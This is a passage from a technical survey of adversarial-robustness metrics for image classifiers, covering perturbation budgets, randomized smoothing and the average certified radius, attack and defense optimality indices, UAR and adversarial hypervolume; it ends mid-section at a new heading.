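Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 photographs reliably misled people. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

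Even perturbations of size 8/255 change the correct label of some images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that the team's own model, ranked first on RobustBench, misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7% of the test set, counted as invalid. For 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong label.

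Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people could label every image the model got right. They propose leaving out the invalid images, which raises their model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The study is small, its participants were also its authors, and they did not label every unaltered image correctly either. Some of the 727 images may therefore have been hard to recognize before the attack. The proposed test set also favours the model used to build it. That model misclassified all the excluded images, so excluding them can only raise its score, but another model may have classified some of them correctly.

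For CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, some images from different classes are so close that no model can be fully robust at 27/255 or above, and tests with people support an upper limit below 25/255. An average over budgets up to 8/255 includes some perturbations that change the correct label. These lower the best possible score but matter little when comparing a model that scores 60% with one that scores 70%. None of these studies measured how quickly the share of changed labels grows between 8/255 and 25/255, so setting an upper limit in that range would require a new test with people. The evidence supports a limit below 0.3 for MNIST and below 16/255 for ImageNet.

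No single limit suits every image. An ℓ2 change of 19 can replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while a random change of the same length is invisible. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without such conflicts is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

In *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020) propose restricting the attacker instead of the budget. The attacker may change an image only if the result stays closer to the original than to any other image in the dataset, so the same altered image can't come from two different originals, however large the budget.

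This removes the conflicts between images in the dataset but not all label changes. MNIST's test digits are at least 0.81 from every training image of another class. After a change of 0.3, a digit is still much closer to its original than to any of those images, yet people gave a new label to about a fifth of the digits the program altered. With an unlimited budget, the best possible classifier under this measure copies the label of the nearest image in the dataset, which is a poor way to recognize photographs.

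### Randomized smoothing and the average certified radius

How an average treats different inputs has been most controversial in research on certified robustness. Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a provable guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If the probability of that label is p, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

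R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.84 gives a certified radius R of about 0.5, and a probability of 0.977 gives about 1.0. At p = 0.5 or below, the formula gives no guarantee.

Since p is unknown in practice, researchers estimate it from N noisy copies and use a lower confidence bound in the formula, typically with N = 100,000 and a 0.1% risk of overestimating p. Even if every copy gets the same label, the bound stays slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

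Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius above ε. The area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε is the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over all images, with misclassified images counted as zero.

Published figures for a CIFAR-10 network confirm that the average certified radius (ACR) equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. With σ = 0.5 and ordinary training on images with added Gaussian noise, certified accuracy falls from 68.7% at a radius of zero to 4.8% at 1.75. The trapezoid rule gives an area of 0.558 up to 1.75. The published ACR is 0.562, and the small difference comes from radii between 1.75 and the maximum of 1.9.

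### The case against the average certified radius

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using the ACR. Its first example is a constant classifier, which gives the same answer for every image. Noise never changes that answer, so p is 1 and the confidence bound approaches 1 as N grows. The certified radius for images of the chosen class therefore grows without limit, and so does the ACR, even though the classifier gets every other class wrong.

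On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier's ACR grows far too slowly with N to matter. With σ = 0.5 and N = 100,000 noisy copies of each image, its ACR is about 0.19. It would need more than 10⁵² copies to reach 0.76, the highest ACR that Sun and colleagues report at this noise level.

The problem is more noticeable with two equally common classes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that has p = 0.9 for the correct class on every image. With σ = 1, their ACRs are:

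| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | p = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The two classifiers swap ranks twice, although neither one changes. The constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies because its radius keeps growing while the other's approaches Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28.

The near-ties come from two very different curves that cross and have almost equal areas under them. With 100 copies, the constant classifier, which is of no use, has a certified accuracy of 50% up to a radius of 1.50. The useful classifier has a certified accuracy of nearly 100% up to a radius of roughly 0.5. Its accuracy then falls steeply, and its average radius is about 0.75.

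Sun and colleagues also object that the ACR rewards progress on easy inputs, those with p near 1, much more than progress on hard ones. For σ = 1, the formula gives:

| p | Radius | Rate at which the radius grows with p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.76 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 38 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 |

With 100,000 noisy copies, raising p from 0 to 0.5 adds no radius, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76.

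The comparison is striking partly because it measures progress in p. An attacker is limited by distance, and an image with p = 0.999 has a larger proven radius than one with a lower p. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that raising p further may not be any easier for easy inputs. The stronger part of their objection is that in any mean of distances, a large gain on images that are already safe can outweigh a complete failure on others.

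The formula itself also affects which inputs count as failures. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, discuss a version that also uses the probability of the second most likely class:

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

If these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.20, the radius is 0.36σ, while the simpler formula gives no guarantee. Some hard inputs therefore add nothing to the usual ACR because the certificate uses the simpler formula. The longer formula requires confidence bounds for several classes at once, which makes each bound looser.

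### Training for easy inputs

To find out whether a focus on easy inputs could explain years of rising ACRs, Sun and colleagues changed Gaussian training in three ways:

1. Partway through training, they discarded images with p below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level.
2. They showed the network images with larger certified radii more often.
3. They searched for noise of the same length as the random noise that would make the network fail, and trained on that.

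On CIFAR-10, this produced the highest ACR of the seven methods compared. At σ = 1, it scored 0.844, ahead of 0.815 for CAT-RS, the next best, even though training had discarded 42% of the images. The lead was only 0.760 to 0.757 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, it was 0.564 to 0.562, and the average over three runs was 0.561, so the two methods are effectively tied.

The certified accuracies at σ = 0.5 show where the gains come from:

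| Radius | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 62.3% | 59.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.7% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.7% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 9.4% | 27.1% | 29.0% |

The method with the highest ACR misclassifies nine more unperturbed images in every hundred than Gaussian training does, but three times as many of its images have a radius above 1.5. Sun and colleagues found that all the other specialized training methods also did worse than Gaussian training at small radii and better at large ones.

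Discarding hard images explains only part of this. On its own at σ = 0.5, it gave an ACR of 0.627, far below 0.760, and improved certified accuracy at every radius tested, including zero. Accuracy at radius zero fell when the researchers used the deliberately difficult noise. At σ = 1, however, discarding lowered accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 46.8%. The experiment therefore shows that a model can lead in ACR while neglecting hard inputs, but not that discarding them is enough to achieve this.

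The ACR has strongly influenced which methods researchers consider best. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from four major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten adapted the model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten reported the ACR, and seven claimed the best results without having higher certified accuracy at every radius.

### Proposed replacements and later work

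Sun and colleagues recommend holding the number of noisy copies fixed and reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, with σ chosen separately for each. This shows what a training method can achieve at any one radius. However, the resulting curve combines several models, and a user can deploy only one at a time.

When the number of copies may vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of p, estimated with a large N. One model is better than another if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its images has a p above it. From this distribution, anyone can work out certified accuracy for a test with fewer copies without running the model again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 copies and a 1% risk of error requires a p of at least 0.81. One of their models meets this requirement on 31.6% of images, so that is its expected certified accuracy.

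For a fixed σ, this distribution is the certified-accuracy curve with a different horizontal axis, because the radius always grows with p. It also can't rank two methods when neither is better along the whole curve. Among the seven training methods at σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues list only one pair in which one method is better throughout.

Their critique seems to have no published rebuttal, but the ACR remains in use. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, from later the same year, still treats it as an important quantity alongside certified accuracy. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and practical security, says more generally that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

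*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), by Sun, Mao and Vechev, who had earlier co-written the critique, addresses the trade-off between small and large radii by letting the noise level σ depend on the image. One smoothed network selects σ, with a certified radius within which the selection stays the same, and another classifies the image with that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The paper reports its gains radius by radius. On CIFAR-10, at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, certified accuracy was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods with adjustable noise. The method needs about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

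### What carries over to attack-based areas

The plain mean of minimal adversarial distances also fails for a constant classifier. No attack can change the classifier's answer on images of the class it always predicts, so their distance is infinite, while all other images have a distance of zero. The mean is therefore infinite, even without noisy copies.

An upper limit T on perturbation size stops a constant classifier from getting the best score. Its area becomes the share of test images in the class it always predicts, times T. On CIFAR-10 this is 0.1 · T, or an average robust accuracy of 10%, and any useful model scores far higher. Dividing by clean accuracy brings the problem back, because the constant classifier keeps its 10% accuracy at every perturbation size and so gets a perfect normalized score of 1.

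The upper limit is less effective if one class is very common. If 90% of the scans in a medical dataset show healthy patients, a model that always answers "healthy" has a robust accuracy of 90% at every budget. Averaging the score within each class first, then across classes, would lower this to 50%.

Attack-based areas don't have the steep relationship between p and the radius, because a minimum-norm attack measures distance directly. Moving the boundary from 1 level to 2 adds as much to the area as moving it from 20 to 21, provided that both moves stay below T. The choice of budgets still affects which inputs influence the score most. Easy inputs can dominate if T is high. With a low T, most of them reach the limit and stop adding to the score, so the differences between models come mainly from hard inputs.

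The three models from the comparison at σ = 0.5 illustrate this. The trapezoid rule and linear interpolation, applied to their published certified accuracies, give:

| Score | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area up to 0.5 | 0.287 | 0.283 | 0.273 |
| Area up to 1.0 | 0.459 | 0.506 | 0.495 |
| Full area (ACR) | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| Median radius | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

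Which model ranks first depends on the upper limit. With a limit of 0.5, the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, Gaussian training is narrowly ahead, but by the area over the full range it is far behind. Distances between classes do little to narrow the choice of limit. In the sample of Risse and colleagues, the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 3.61 apart in ℓ2. Half that distance gives a limit of 1.8, which includes almost the whole range.

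The median also limits the influence of easy inputs. A constant classifier, for example, has a median distance of zero unless its class makes up at least half of the dataset. But the median does not reflect gains on the hardest images. If a new version of a model reduces the share of misclassified images from 40% to 20%, and the newly correct images have small positive distances, the median stays the same.

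Reporting several percentiles would show more. For example, the 25th percentile is the budget up to which about three quarters of images remain robust. It is zero for all three models above, because each misclassifies more than a quarter of the images even without perturbation. From the whole curve, readers can get every percentile and the area up to any limit T, so they can check whether a model's lead depends on the choice of T.

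## Scoring attacks and models against the best in a pool

An area of 7.6 levels under a robustness curve is hard to judge without a reference. Nobody knows how small a perfect attack would make the area, or how large a perfect model could make it. Researchers therefore build a reference curve from the best result found so far on each image. They can use this method to score attacks on one model, or models under one set of attacks.

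### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

Suppose several minimum-norm attacks have run on the same model. For each image x, the evaluator keeps the smallest distance that any attack a in the pool found:

d*(x) = minₐ dₐ(x)

The robustness curve of these distances is the attack frontier. It is never above the curve of any single attack, so it is the tightest upper bound on true robust accuracy that the pool provides.

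The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) measures how close one attack comes to the frontier. The upper limit T is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, ρ(0) is clean accuracy, and Aₐ and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier up to T:

AOI(a) = [ ρ(0) · T − Aₐ ] / [ ρ(0) · T − A* ]

An attack that found nothing up to T would leave an area of ρ(0) · T under its curve. The numerator is therefore the area that the attack being scored removes, and the denominator is the area that the whole pool removes. The index is 0 for an attack that removes nothing and 1 for an attack whose curve coincides with the frontier.

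Here is an example with two attacks and five images, with distances in levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Area up to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 5.4 |
| Attack Q | 0 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 5.8 |
| Frontier | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4.8 |

Clean accuracy is 80% and the frontier reaches zero at 12, so an attack that found no adversarial examples would have an area of 9.6. P has an index of (9.6 − 5.4)/(9.6 − 4.8), or 87.5%, and Q has 79.2%.

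The same error lowers the index less on a model that is harder to attack, so an index of 99% doesn't mean that the attack overestimates distances by 1%. If the fifth image were much more robust, with distances of 30 for P and 33 for Q, T would rise to 30 and P's index to 96.2%, even though P's only mistake would still be the three extra levels on the fourth image. Cinà and colleagues, who introduced the index in *AttackBench* under the name "optimality", intended this effect.

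On a single model, the index and the area rank attacks in the same order. The division matters when averaging over models, because a plain average of areas would give the most weight to the most robust and accurate models. Cinà and colleagues averaged the index over five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, allowing each attack up to 2,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, the best attacks scored 98.4% in ℓ0, 93.2% in ℓ1, 92.9% in ℓ2 and 97.6% in ℓ∞. Since none reached 100%, even the best attack in each norm missed some smaller perturbations that others found.

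### Choosing a combination of attacks

Running every attack in the pool to its limit would give the frontier, but it takes far too many queries for routine testing. Scionis and colleagues looked for smaller combinations of attacks that come close to it. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm methods, including FMN and their own APGDmin, though not every method works in every norm. Random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes each had a separate allowance of up to 1,000 queries.

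The number of possible combinations is too large to check them all, so they used a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. List every way to raise one attack's allowance to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000, without exceeding the total allowed.
3. For each option, calculate how much the average AOI of the combination would rise over a set of training models, and divide by the number of added queries.
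4. Apply the option with the highest gain per query.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no option fits or none improves the average.

Suppose the average is 95.0%. Giving 100 queries to one attack would raise it to 95.3%, and giving 400 to another would raise it to 95.8%. The algorithm picks the first because it gains 0.3 points per hundred queries, while the second gains only 0.2. The researchers could test each allowance on saved distances without rerunning the attack.

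A random restart can receive queries only if the combination already includes the attack's ordinary run, and a run aimed at a less likely wrong class can't receive more queries than one aimed at a more likely wrong class.

The combinations were saved at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. In ℓ∞, the 12,000-query combination uses 7,500 queries on two versions of APGDmin with different losses, 3,500 on an attack called PDPGD and 1,000 on FMN. The ℓ2 combinations leave out DDN, the best single ℓ2 attack in *AttackBench*. An attack helps a combination only on images where it beats the others, so a weaker attack on average can be more useful than a stronger one if it succeeds on different images.

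### Results against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The average AOI on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks wasn't overfitted to the training models. With 12,000 queries, the results on the 13 held-out models were:

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
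| Average AOI, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Average AOI, combination | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Models where the combination has an equal or higher AOI | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models where it finds equal or lower robust accuracy at the reference budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average robust accuracy at the reference budget, compared with AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

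In ℓ2, the combination is clearly stronger. Even with 4,000 queries, it matches or beats AutoAttack's AOI on 12 of the 13 models, and its lower robust accuracies at the reference budget confirm that AutoAttack missed real errors.

The ℓ∞ results are closer. The average indices differ by only about 0.3 points, and AutoAttack's areas are interpolated linearly between ten measured points, so some of the combination's ten wins may be due to the interpolation. At the reference budgets, which need no interpolation, AutoAttack finds a lower robust accuracy on eight of the 13 models. The largest difference is on an ImageNet model, where AutoAttack reaches 32.2% with 3,244 queries per image and the combination reaches 33.1% with 12,000. This comparison favours AutoAttack because it uses all its queries at the reference budget, while the combination has to find the whole curve.

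There is no comparison with AutoAttack in ℓ0. The combination's AOI there is between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models, but this shows only that it finds nearly everything the full pool finds.

### The defense frontier and the Defense Optimality Index

To score models instead of attacks, Scionis and colleagues ran the same combination on every model f in a pool and kept the largest distance for each image:

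d_def(x) = max over f of d(x; f)

The curve of these distances is the defense frontier. It describes a hypothetical model that matches the most robust model in the pool on each image. The frontier can be above every real model's curve at a given budget, because different models are most robust on different images.

The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides a model's area by the area under the defense frontier:

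DOI(f) = A_f(T) / A_def(T)

The upper limit T is now the budget at which the defense frontier reaches zero, and it is the same for all models. Scionis and colleagues computed the index for 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models. The highest scores on CIFAR-10 were 72.2% in ℓ0, 81.9% in ℓ1, 82.0% in ℓ2 and 87.7% in ℓ∞.

The ranking turns out to be a familiar one. If all distances are finite, it follows in three steps:

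1. No model's distance on an image exceeds the frontier's distance on that image.
2. T is the frontier's largest distance, so no distance of any model exceeds T.
3. Since the limit never cuts off a distance, each model's area is its mean minimal adversarial distance.

The index is therefore

DOI(f) = Σᵢ d(xᵢ; f) / Σᵢ d_def(xᵢ)

The denominator is the same for every model, so the DOI ranks models exactly as their mean minimal distance does. Adding a model to the pool can increase the denominator but not decrease it. If the denominator increases, the other models' scores all shrink by the same factor and keep their order, because their distances don't change.

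The earlier example with models A and B illustrates this. On the same five images, let A's distances be 0, 9, 9, 10 and 10 and B's 0, 3, 6, 16 and 20. Then a model C joins the pool, with distances of 12, 0, 0, 0 and 25:

| | Mean distance | DOI without C | DOI with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.6 | 70% | 54% |
| Model B | 9.0 | 83% | 63% |
| Model C | 7.4 | – | 52% |
| Frontier | 10.8, then 14.2 with C | 100% | 100% |

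C gets three of the five images wrong, yet it lowers A's score by 16 points and B's by 20. A's score remains 84% of B's.

The derivation fails if some distances are infinite, as they are for a constant classifier. If an attack finds no adversarial example for an image, the evaluator has to assign a distance, and that value can affect the ranking.

### Equal weight for every budget

Scionis and colleagues present the DOI as a way to rank models without selecting a reference budget. It does avoid relying on a single budget, but it still gives equal weight to every budget up to the end of the defense frontier. In the example, B ranks above A only because the frontier extends beyond 14.5 levels.

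The frontier ends at the largest distance in the pool, even if a change of that size would alter the image's true label.

On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, this weighting changes the order at the top:

| Model | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | DOI |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (Cui and colleagues) | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| C19 (Wang and colleagues) | 67.8% | 83.7% |
| C6 (Gowal and colleagues) | 66.7% | 87.7% |
| C20 (Xu and colleagues) | 64.7% | 79.5% |
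| C17 (Pang and colleagues) | 62.6% | 81.7% |

C4 and C19 lead at 8/255, but C6 has the highest DOI. C20 and C17 also swap order. C4's lead over C6 at 8/255 is 12 images out of 1,000, which could be partly chance. C6 is about 5% ahead of C4 by mean distance.

C6's curve must therefore be above C4's at some other budget. Scionis and colleagues observed only one ℓ∞ crossing above the reference budget, between two ImageNet models. Either C6 gains its whole lead at budgets below 8/255, or they overlooked a crossing.

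There are larger reversals elsewhere. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the model that is narrowly first at 4/255 is fourth by DOI, with 75.0% to the leader's 83.9%. At the reference budget on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, C19 is more than 11 points ahead of C9, the model trained against three norms, but C9 is slightly ahead by DOI, with 60.4% to 59.5%. The near-tie in DOI doesn't show that their curves cross above the reference budget. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise choosing between models by the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

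### The same models in other norms

C6's first place in ℓ∞ doesn't carry over to other norms. These are the DOI ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Averaging over budgets removes the dependence on one perturbation size, but a model can still rank first in one norm and sixteenth in another. C9 was trained against several norms, yet it ranks near the top in ℓ0 and ℓ1 and near the bottom in ℓ∞. But three ImageNet models from Singh and colleagues, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks, are among the top four in every norm.

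Scores in different norms aren't directly comparable either, because each norm has its own frontier. Averaging the four scores would also remove the guarantee that adding new models leaves the order unchanged. Suppose one model scores 80% in ℓ0 and 50% in ℓ∞, and another scores 50% and 70%. The first has the better average, 65% to 60%. If a new model doubles the area under the ℓ0 frontier, the ℓ0 scores fall to 40% and 25%, and the second model then has the better average, 47.5% to 45%.

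### Limits of the pool

Scionis and colleagues point out that both frontiers are only the best results in their pool, and that the DOI is relative to the models included. They released a fixed reference pool so everyone can score new models against the same frontier. The choice of pool doesn't affect rankings within one norm, but it matters when comparing scores from different studies.

The choice of attacks is a more serious problem. The pool contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so they may overestimate the distances for a model that hides useful gradients, which would raise its rank. The inflated distances would also raise the defense frontier and lower every other model's score. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack partly to catch such models. Scionis and colleagues say that anyone can add black-box attacks to the pool, since the method needs only a distance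 for each image.

Giving an attack more queries can also raise a model's DOI. Additional queries can only lower the model's curve, but they can lower the frontier by a larger proportion. In ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, C9's DOI rose from 60.8% with 4,000 queries to 64.6% with 12,000. A rise in DOI therefore doesn't mean that the model is more robust than previously measured. The rankings changed little, and were identical at all three query levels in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

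The limit of 12,000 queries doesn't include the runs needed to assemble the frontier. Someone first has to run every attack on all the reference models, though adding an attack later requires running only the new one.

### Comparing with models trained for the attack

An older score uses specially trained models as the reference instead of the best results in a pool. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, wanted to know how well a model resists types of change it never met in training, such as warping, simulated fog or snow. Their score for an attack A is the Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR):

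UAR(A) = 100 · Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ), for six sizes ε₁ to ε₆

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that networks of a fixed architecture reach at the same perturbation size after training against that attack. According to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the research, a score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence built with knowledge of the attack. The formula does not cap the score at 100, so a model with a better architecture could score higher.

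For ℓ∞ attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the reference values are:

| Size (levels) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% |

They add up to 362.8. An ordinarily trained network had a UAR of 7.3, so its average accuracy over the six sizes was 4.4%. These accuracies aren't comparable with AutoAttack's, because the attacks aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class per image, which makes them easier to resist.

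Kang and colleagues used adversarially trained networks to choose the range of perturbation sizes. The range starts at the largest size that barely reduces accuracy and ends where accuracy falls below 25% or people become confused. OpenAI warns that too narrow a range can reverse the conclusions. For example, a network trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist small warps well but failed against larger ones.

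For a single attack, the UAR has a fixed denominator, so like the DOI it ranks models by an average over budgets, but with very different weights. Each ℓ∞ size is twice the previous one, so the sizes of 1, 2 and 4 levels receive half of the weight, although budgets up to 4 make up only an eighth of the range up to 32. Model A's accuracies at the six sizes add up to 320 and model B's to 280, so the UAR ranks A first, while the DOI ranks B first.

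Kang and colleagues also averaged UAR over six attacks, none of them ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and called the result mUAR. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of different sizes scored:

| Training size (levels) | Clean accuracy | UAR for ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

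Increasing the training size from 4 to 16 levels made networks more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but less robust, on average, to the other six attacks. The best network trained against ℓ2 attacks had an mUAR of 50.7. Training against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks took twice the computation and raised the mUAR only to 50.9.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, also compare each model with networks trained for the attack, but they divide before averaging. Their competitiveness ratio is the average of accuracy divided by reference accuracy, over nine attack types at 20 strengths each. This gives more weight to strengths at which the reference network does badly. Suppose its accuracy is 80% under a weak attack and 10% under a strong one:

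| | Weak attack | Strong attack | Sum divided by sum | Average of the two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 72% | 2% | 82% | 55% |
| Second model | 60% | 10% | 78% | 88% |

The first model scores higher if the accuracies are added before dividing, as in UAR, but the second scores higher if the ratios are averaged. When ratios are averaged, changing the set of reference networks can also change how models rank under a single attack type.

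Dai and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 models, the best of which had an average ratio of 67.8%. They also scored each model by its lowest ratio over all 180 attacks, and the highest score was only 3.3%. The top three models by this measure ranked fourth to sixth by average ratio.

The 2023 revision of the UAR paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, dropped both the reference networks and the average over sizes. Its new score is the plain average accuracy under eight attacks, calculated separately for low, medium and high distortion. The main results use only the medium level, at which the researchers confirmed with a human study that people could still recognize the images.

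## Adversarial hypervolume: definition and computation

A robustness curve records whether a model is right, but not how close it is to being wrong. Suppose two models both recognize an attacked photograph of a cat, but one gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 5%, while the other gives them 48% and 47%. Robust accuracy counts both predictions as correct. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong et al., 2024) proposed the adversarial hypervolume (AH), a score that distinguishes them. Like the area under the robustness curve, AH averages over perturbation sizes, but it also measures how far the correct class is ahead.

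### The attacker's two goals

A fixed-budget attack is designed to lower confidence, and a minimum-norm attack to keep the perturbation small. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker pursues both goals at once. They credit Suzuki and colleagues with a similar approach, which had been tried on only one type of network.

They measure confidence with the confidence margin, the probability of the true class y minus the highest probability of any other class:

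m(x + δ) = p_y(x + δ) − max over i ≠ y of pᵢ(x + δ)

In the cat example, the margins are 0.85 and 0.01. A negative margin means the model is wrong. AH replaces negative margins with zero, so it counts narrow and confident mistakes the same.

This margin compares probabilities, so it depends on the scale of the logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 with the first class correct, the margin is 0.73, but halving all three logits lowers it to 0.40.

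### Pareto dominance and the adversarial frontier

With two goals, there is usually no single best perturbation. Multi-objective optimization, the study of problems with several competing goals, deals with this through Pareto dominance. One perturbation dominates another if it is at least as good for the attacker on both goals and strictly better on at least one. Consider three perturbations of the same image:

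| Perturbation | Size (levels) | Confidence margin |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.6 |
| Q | 4 | 0.3 |
| R | 5 | 0.4 |

Q dominates R because it is smaller and leaves a lower margin. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, since P is smaller but Q leaves a lower margin. A perturbation is Pareto optimal if no other perturbation dominates it. Plotting the size and margin of every Pareto-optimal perturbation gives the Pareto front, which Guo and colleagues call the adversarial frontier.

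As a function of perturbation size z, the frontier is the lowest margin the attacker can reach:

F(z) = min { max(0, m(x + δ)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ z }

F never rises as z grows, because it allows any change of size at most z, so a larger z only gives the attacker more choices. Guo and colleagues also say this, but their formula requires a change of size exactly z. That version could rise, since a model might resist every change of exactly eight levels and still fail on a change of six.

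F starts at the margin on the unaltered image and reaches zero at the minimal adversarial distance d. It stays at zero for larger perturbations, but these are not Pareto optimal because they don't lower the margin further. A minimum-norm attack finds only the point where the frontier reaches zero.

The following image will serve as an example, with perturbation size as a fraction of the maximum budget:

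| Size | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Soft-constraint attacks minimize a weighted sum of size and confidence, w · size + margin, and would miss part of this frontier. Among the five points, the sum is lowest at size 1 when w is below 0.4, at size 0.75 when w is between 0.4 and 1.07, and at the unaltered image when w is higher. No value of w makes the sum lowest at 0.25 or 0.5. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by running a fixed-budget attack at each size.

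### The hypervolume indicator

The hypervolume indicator turns a set of trade-offs into one number. Zitzler and Thiele (1999), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, called it the "size of the space covered" and used it to compare programs that choose items for two to four knapsacks to maximize the profit from each. For two knapsacks, each solution is a point whose coordinates are the two profits. The indicator is the total area covered by the rectangles drawn from the origin to each point, counting overlaps once.

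For example, solutions with profits of (4, 2) and (2, 5) have rectangles with areas of 8 and 10, which overlap by 4, so together they cover an area of 14. A third solution with (3, 3) raises the area to 15. A solution with (2, 2) adds nothing, because both original solutions dominate it.

If the goals are to be minimized, as with cost and energy use, the rectangles need a different corner. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define the indicator for a set of points S with a reference point r, which is a limit on how bad each value may be:

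H(S) = area of { q : p ≤ q ≤ r for some p in S }

Here p ≤ q means that p is no larger than q in either coordinate. With more than two goals, the area becomes a volume or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute the indicator's popularity largely to strict monotonicity, which means that a set of solutions has a larger hypervolume than any set it dominates. They know of no indicator with this property that doesn't use hypervolume.

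If neither of two solution sets dominates the other, which one has the larger hypervolume can depend on the reference point. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), the first and second sets have hypervolumes of 44 and 40 with a reference point of (11, 9), but 48 and 49 with (10, 11).

### Why a larger area means a more robust model

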